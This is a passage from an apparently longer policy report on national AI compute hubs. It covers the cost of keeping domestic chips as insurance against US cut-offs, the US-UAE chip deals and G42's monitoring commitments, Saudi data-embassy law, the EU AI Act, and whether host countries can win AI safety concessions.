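and in practice about 24, or three standard servers, to leave room for users' requests. At the $40,000 per accelerator assumed for the hypothetical hub, that is a little under $1 million. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of domestic machines for sensitive government work at tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and $100 million would buy 2,500 accelerators, enough for about a hundred copies.

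Those chips are nearly always American, so the hedge protects against losing a model but not against years without new chips, because it lasts only as long as the current machines. In a physical attack, it works only if the country has already stored the weights and found chips somewhere else.

### Which hubs would have helped

In June most users could move to another commercial model, and in March data centres in other countries provided the help. No state-built hub played a visible part in either case. A longer cut-off would have tested the types of hub differently, judging by who runs them and where they are located.

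| | Foreign models withdrawn | New chips delayed | Data centre attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| University supercomputer, such as Isambard-AI | Local staff could serve an open-weight model | Research continues on old chips | A single site, so it needs a partner elsewhere |
| Campus for foreign tenants, such as Stargate UAE | Helps only if domestic users hold capacity and can load their own models | Tenants may leave for newer chips | The largest and most obvious target |
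| Subsidised chips from many suppliers, as in India | Domestic operators could serve open-weight models | Old chips keep running, but supply stops growing | Spread across sites, so some capacity survives |
| Private growth zones, as in Britain | Helps only if contracts reserve capacity | The private owners bear most of the cost | Depends on how many sites there are |

The supercomputer and the Indian scheme come out best when foreign models disappear because domestic staff control the machines.

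### Are cut-offs too rare to plan for?

The June order was the first American export control on access to a specific AI model, and the outage lasted 18 days. One could fairly argue that governments should not spend billions to insure against so short an outage. Rozenshtein observed at the time that Washington also wanted a quick settlement, because a long ban could damage confidence in the whole American AI industry. But CEPA's *Mythos danger false alarm* says that European and Asian customers are looking at other suppliers, including Chinese ones. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation to satellite navigation. Despite decades of alliance with the United States, Europe built Galileo because Washington might deny it GPS in a crisis.

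These losses explain why the suspension was short, but they give less reason to think it won't happen again. The Commerce Department bore none of them directly and acted within days of the model's release. Much of the loss to the United States also came from Americans losing access to the models. If AI companies learn to verify nationality, the next order could shut out only foreigners, which would do less harm to the United States and be easier to prolong.

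The minister's reply is weakest for chips. Delaying a chip licence interrupts nobody's work, so it doesn't provoke the immediate anger that switching off a service would. While accelerators are scarce, Nvidia can sell the held-up chips to somebody else, so the delay does the United States little harm.

The price of insurance also varies a lot between countries. Suppose a government keeps 500 accelerators for open-weight models. They cost $20 million, or $4 million a year over five years. If the chance of a serious cut-off is 5 percent a year, the purchase pays for itself when a cut-off would otherwise do at least

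$4 million / 0.05 = $80 million

of damage. Losing one new model for 18 days probably wouldn't cost most governments that much, but losing every American model for six months could. Woodward and Rogoyski also expect the people who test and adapt the models to cost tens of millions of dollars a year. At $20 million a year for staff, the damage would have to reach $480 million. A country that already runs a public supercomputer employs many of these people anyway, so its true figure is much closer to $80 million.

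## The record of bargaining over AI safety rules

The June suspension showed what a supplier's government can do to users abroad. A country that hosts data centres might have some power of its own. If foreign companies train models there, it could ask to test those models, require prompt reports of accidents, or stop work it considers dangerous. But in the agreements governments have announced so far, the supplier's side set nearly all the conditions.

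### What a host could demand

The argument for regulating AI through its hardware took its current form in early 2024. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) pointed out that anyone can copy data, algorithms or a trained model, while chips are physical objects. A large cluster is detectable because it needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, and excludable because its owner can keep people off it. Computing is also quantifiable, and a handful of companies control the supply of chips. The concentrated supply gives power to the United States and its allies rather than to hosts, but hosts can use the other three properties because the machines are on their land.

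*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what a government could ask of companies that provide computing power. It compares these companies to banks, which have to identify their customers, and airlines, which have to check their passengers. Providers would secure their machines against theft of model weights, record how much computing each customer used, verify who their customers were, and refuse or cut off those who broke the rules.

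Providers already have much of this information because they bill for it. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 accelerators for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, and each carries out 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The total is

10,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (2.6 × 10⁶) ≈ 10²⁵ operations,

which is the level at which EU law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". The operator could work this out from an invoice and the chip's specifications. Heim and colleagues think that providers could probably also tell training from inference. Without seeing the customer's code and data, though, they could not check what a model had learned from or whether its developer had run a particular safety test.

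A developer can also train a model in one country and refine it in another, so a single host sees only part of the process. Better algorithms gradually weaken any fixed computing threshold. If they halve the computing needed every eight months, as Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate implies, a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train would take an eighth of that two years later.

Richardson and colleagues explain that international law lets a state regulate what happens on its territory and what its own companies do abroad. An American operator in Abu Dhabi is therefore subject to both governments. If their orders conflict, the result depends on which government can enforce its order and how far the company cooperates.

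### What governments have adopted

The United States came closest to the scheme that Heim and colleagues proposed. An executive order of October 2023 required developers to report very large training runs. It also told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. The department proposed the rule for cloud companies in January 2024, but President Trump revoked the order a year later, before the rule was final.

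Laws that regulate AI developers still use compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations, and a 2025 California law uses 10²⁶. Both count operations wherever the chips are, so a country gains nothing under either law by hosting them.

Governments regulate data centres on their territory, but mostly over energy. The EU requires sites with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy and water use. In December 2025 Ireland's energy regulator required new data centres to provide generation or storage to match their demand and to cover most of their consumption with additional renewable power. Ireland could insist on this because companies wanted connections to its grid. A host with scarce electricity can therefore win costly concessions, at least on a subject its voters care about.

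The location of the chips can also decide which country's law governs a model's training. The photo agency Getty Images sued the British company Stability AI for training an image generator on its pictures. Getty dropped that part of its case in 2025 because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. If the chips had been there, a British judge could have ruled on it. This was a copyright case, but a host country's safety law could apply to training runs on its territory for the same reason.

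### What the UAE agreed to

The UAE's dealings with Washington provide the fullest public record of bargaining over a hub. They began with Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024. The two companies signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement", though neither government is a party to it. Microsoft (2024) called the agreement binding and said the companies had developed it in close consultation with the UAE and US governments. G42 had also removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from its operations, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

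Microsoft seems to have written much of the agreement. It later said that it consulted both governments and members of both parties in Congress "as we drafted" the text, and changed it in response. The agreement requires both companies to "meet or exceed U.S. standards" in cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection, responsible AI and checks on customers.

The safety rules also came from Microsoft, an American company, though they will probably make G42's AI safer if it follows them. Microsoft said in *Another important step in advancing responsible AI to serve the world* (2024) that G42 was adopting its responsible-AI policies. They cover how applications are designed and used, cybersecurity during training, and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. G42 also stopped dealing with anyone on the US government's screening list of restricted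 organisations, and a joint compliance committee meets every quarter.

G42 also released its own Frontier AI Safety Framework in February 2025, according to The National (2025), and set up a responsible-AI foundation in Abu Dhabi with Microsoft and MBZUAI. The foundation gives Emirati researchers a place in discussions about standards but has no authority over what Microsoft or OpenAI release.

#### The 2025 partnership and the chip licences

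The US-UAE partnership of May 2025 set the terms for the Abu Dhabi campus. In the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), Lutnick announced that "American companies will operate the data centers". The two governments agreed to strengthen checks on who uses the campus, whose computing is "reserved for US hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies) "and approved cloud service providers". The UAE also promised to "further align their national security regulations with the United States", according to the White House, as quoted by Arab Times. Lutnick said on social media that Washington would authorise advanced data centres abroad only if it had approved their operators, The National reported.

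G42 wanted to own chips as well as house them. In October 2025, after Washington had reportedly left G42 out of the first sales, a spokesperson told Semafor that the company's "gold-standard" security would keep the chips from reaching China (*G42 leans on security in US chip talks*, 2025). The following month Washington let G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the US Department of Commerce made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and said its export-control bureau would monitor compliance.

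By February 2026 G42 had agreed to build a monitoring system called a common operating picture. According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, it uses cryptography to track every workload on a cluster and shows American partners in real time who is using the chips. The system closely resembles the record keeping and verification that Heim and colleagues proposed. G42 is piloting it in the UAE, but the system's stated purpose is to reassure American officials.

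Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, called the system voluntary. G42 did offer it, but refusing would have been risky. After talks in March, the State Department promised continued access to American chips "with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

#### A deadline to become American

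In July 2026 Washington gave the UAE a better export status. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets Emirati government agencies and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, receive advanced chips without a licence. G42 and its cloud subsidiary, Core42, can do so only until 6 April 2027. After that, they must either have become "U.S. companies" or apply again.

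Morgan Lewis notes in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) that the Commerce Department did not define what becoming a US company means. The law firm expects the rule to become a template for other partners. Bloomberg reported, according to The Next Web, that G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. G42 declined to comment. If it did sell, its engineers could stay in Abu Dhabi, but Washington could give orders to their employer directly. G42 would then be less valuable to the UAE in a cut-off, because part of its value is that it runs clusters as an Emirati company.

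In return, the UAE has a promise of far more chips than most countries can buy, and G42 now buys them without a licence, though only temporarily. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, has defended the new status against commentary he called "inaccurate" and thinks it will strengthen AI security. His view is plausible if security means keeping chips and model weights from thieves and from China.

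In explaining the July rule, the Commerce Department cited military cooperation against Iran, trade, Emirati investment in the United States and the UAE's export controls. It did not mention testing models for dangerous abilities. None of the published terms gives an Emirati regulator the right to examine a model that OpenAI trains or runs in Abu Dhabi. In June 2025 the chairman of the House China Select Committee (2025) pressed for stricter terms for hosts, urging Lutnick to include guardrails in similar deals with other countries.

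### Data embassies and Saudi Arabia's draft law

Some hosts are offering to give up authority. A data embassy is a set of servers that a country keeps abroad under its own law. Estonia set one up in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement to protect copies of its state records. Luxembourg's officials cannot enter it without Estonia's permission. Similarly, under a 2018 Bahraini law, data that foreign commercial customers store in Bahraini data centres stays subject to the law of their home country.

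Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for comment in April 2025. It would create three types of hub:

| Type | Who would run it | Whose law would apply |
|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government, for its own use | That government's, under an agreement with Riyadh |
| Extended | A company with the backing of a foreign government | That government's |
| Virtual | A company in Saudi Arabia with foreign customers | That of a designated foreign country, for the customers' content |

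A Saudi regulator would have little say over a model that a guest trained in a private or extended hub. Supporters see such arrangements as useful to both sides. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026), written with the consultancy Bain & Company, proposes a common framework for "digital embassies" so that countries can extend their AI infrastructure beyond their borders. A country short of electricity could then use Saudi power without accepting Saudi law. Despite its legal immunity, it would still depend on Saudi Arabia to keep the power on.

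A host that gives up authority over a hub may still get safety rules at least as strong as its own, depending on which country runs the hub. If Germany ran a hub near Riyadh, German and EU rules would apply there, while a guest country with no AI rules would bring none. The host could also keep some authority by writing exceptions into the agreement, such as a ban on certain uses or a right to be told about serious accidents.

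### Do hosts compete by loosening rules?

Heim and colleagues warned that if only some countries supervised compute, AI work could move to places with weaker oversight. The behaviour of host governments fits this warning. The UAE has held back from binding AI rules to avoid discouraging investors. Britain promised a law on the most powerful models in July 2024 and then postponed it while trying to attract data centres, though the new American administration's hostility to AI regulation explains the delay at least as well.

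Companies have shown much less sign of responding to looser safety rules. OpenAI would gain little legal freedom by training in Abu Dhabi, because American export law applies to it there and EU law applies to whatever it sells in Europe. The Gulf attracts such companies mainly with electricity, money and speed. Host governments may therefore be giving up authority for little in return.

Competition between hosts has tightened some rules. Because the US government decides who gets chips, G42 had a reason to offer better security and more monitoring than Abu Dhabi required. No comparable buyer or supplier rewards a host for testing models well.

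Loosening rules is a greater danger in two situations. The first is when developers have neither American headquarters nor European customers, because they have fewer other laws to obey and a permissive host would make more difference to them. The second is when a rule depends on where training takes place. As the Getty case shows, a developer can avoid a country's copyright law on training by using chips somewhere else.

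### The EU: rules through market access

The EU AI Act applies to companies that put a model on the European market, wherever they trained it. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the developer must notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. By the estimates used earlier for South Korea and Switzerland, A.X K1 took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations and Apertus 6.3 × 10²⁴, both below the threshold. Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶, which is 50 times the threshold. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to a model to evaluate it, and to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

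The EU has a legal right to test foreign models, which no host country has obtained by offering land and power. It has this right although European companies run few of the world's AI cloud regions and supply none of the leading accelerators. García-Herrero and Dutta (2026), in *Programmable Sovereignty*, draw on the legal scholar Anu Bradford's work to explain why such rules reach beyond Europe. Global companies often find it cheaper to follow the strictest rules everywhere than to make a different product for each market. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for complying with the AI Act.

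García-Herrero and Dutta also think rules are weak without computing power behind them, because a supplier can withdraw its models when countries need them most. They propose that countries pool enough compute to move critical work, test models and keep operating during a disruption. This reserve would not end their dependence, but it would let them survive a withdrawal and negotiate to regain access.

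Regulators do risk companies withdrawing their products. In 2024 Meta decided not to release some of its new models in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation, and it later refused to sign the code. A pooled reserve of compute would not have made those models available there, because Meta was withholding the models rather than servers. Compute gives a regulator a fallback, but its power to make a company comply comes mostly from the size of its market. The EU has about 450 million people and the UAE about 11 million, so a small state that copied the AI Act would have much less effect.

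Governments that host data centres could regulate models that market-access rules may miss. The EU's AI Act mainly applies once a company puts a model on the EU market, and lawyers disagree about how far it covers models that a developer uses only internally. Some of the greatest risks may come from internal use, for example if a company uses an unreleased model to run its own research. A government hosting the data centre could require a report before a training run begins. So far, hosts of the large foreign campuses have not done so.

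### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute, which opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. In 2024 it and its American counterpart tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release, though no law required the companies to allow this. Isambard-AI did not fully open until July 2025, so Britain gained this access before it had a large AI hub.

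Expertise is a better explanation. The institute grew out of a taskforce with £100 million of public money, and it recruited people from the leading companies, including Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Developers get skilled outside testing, and the British government can draw on its security agencies' knowledge of threats. London already had many AI researchers to hire, an advantage that most countries wanting a hub lack.

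How much domestic compute the institute needs depends on the work.

| Work | Where the model runs | Chips the testers need |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a private model before release | On the developer's servers | Almost none |
| Testing a very large open-weight model | On chips that the testers own or rent | About 24 for each copy |
| Training and altering smaller models to study safeguards | On chips that the testers own or rent | Hundreds or more, for days or weeks |

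Suppose the institute ran eight copies of a model as large as Kimi K3 all year. It would use

8 × 24 × 8,760 ≈ 1.7 million GPU-hours,

or about 3.5 percent of Isambard-AI's yearly capacity. Renting that much would cost $3.4 million to $5 million at $2 to $3 an hour. A country that wants to test models therefore needs a few hundred chips at most to begin, and its real difficulty is finding the testers. Owning the chips helps with secrecy, because officials may not want to test a model's knowledge of biological weapons on somebody else's cloud.

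Access that depends on goodwill can also disappear. The American order of June 2026 covered all foreign persons, which on its face included British government testers. The institute could have kept studying open-weight models on its own machines, but not the models that Washington had switched off.

### Has any host won a safety concession?

None of the agreements described here includes a safety concession that the host clearly won by hosting. The closest is a memorandum that Britain and OpenAI signed in July 2025, in which OpenAI agreed to explore investing in British data centres, including in the AI Growth Zones, and to share more technical information with the AI Security Institute. But the institute had already tested an OpenAI model in 2024, and OpenAI has since shelved its British Stargate project. If OpenAI keeps cooperating with the institute, the data centres were probably not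 the reason.

Host governments may have won concessions in private, since chip licences and company contracts are mostly confidential. But a government that secured the right to test a frontier model would have good reason to announce it.

One explanation for the absence is that it is too early. The Abu Dhabi buildings are only now starting up, and under the obsolescing bargain hosts gain power only after investors have sunk their money. But waiting alone is unlikely to help the UAE much, because most of the capital in Abu Dhabi is Emirati and Washington has put a deadline on G42's permission to buy new chips.

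The other explanation is that the lever is weak, and how weak depends on how easily a tenant can go elsewhere. In the hypothetical 100-megawatt hub from the theory section, foreign tenants use 42,000 chips. At $2 an hour, they pay

42,000 × 8,760 × $2 ≈ $736 million a year.

Suppose the tenants earn 10 percent on top of that, or about $74 million a year. If moving to another country would delay them by a year, they should accept a safety test that costs them $10 million. If they could move within a month, they would lose only about $6 million and should refuse. Because grid connections are scarce, some hosts are probably in the stronger position. A modest demand, such as notice of very large training runs or a report after a serious accident, might cost a tenant much less than $10 million.

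A host's leverage is probably too weak to block a frontier model but strong enough to win smaller requests. Timing cannot explain why hosts have not won those, because a host can make them before it signs. The simplest explanation is that the hosts wanted other things more. The UAE used its bargaining power to get chips, and Saudi Arabia has proposed giving up legal authority to attract guests. Ireland made costly demands of data centres because its grid was under strain, and no host of a large foreign campus has yet faced similar pressure over AI safety.
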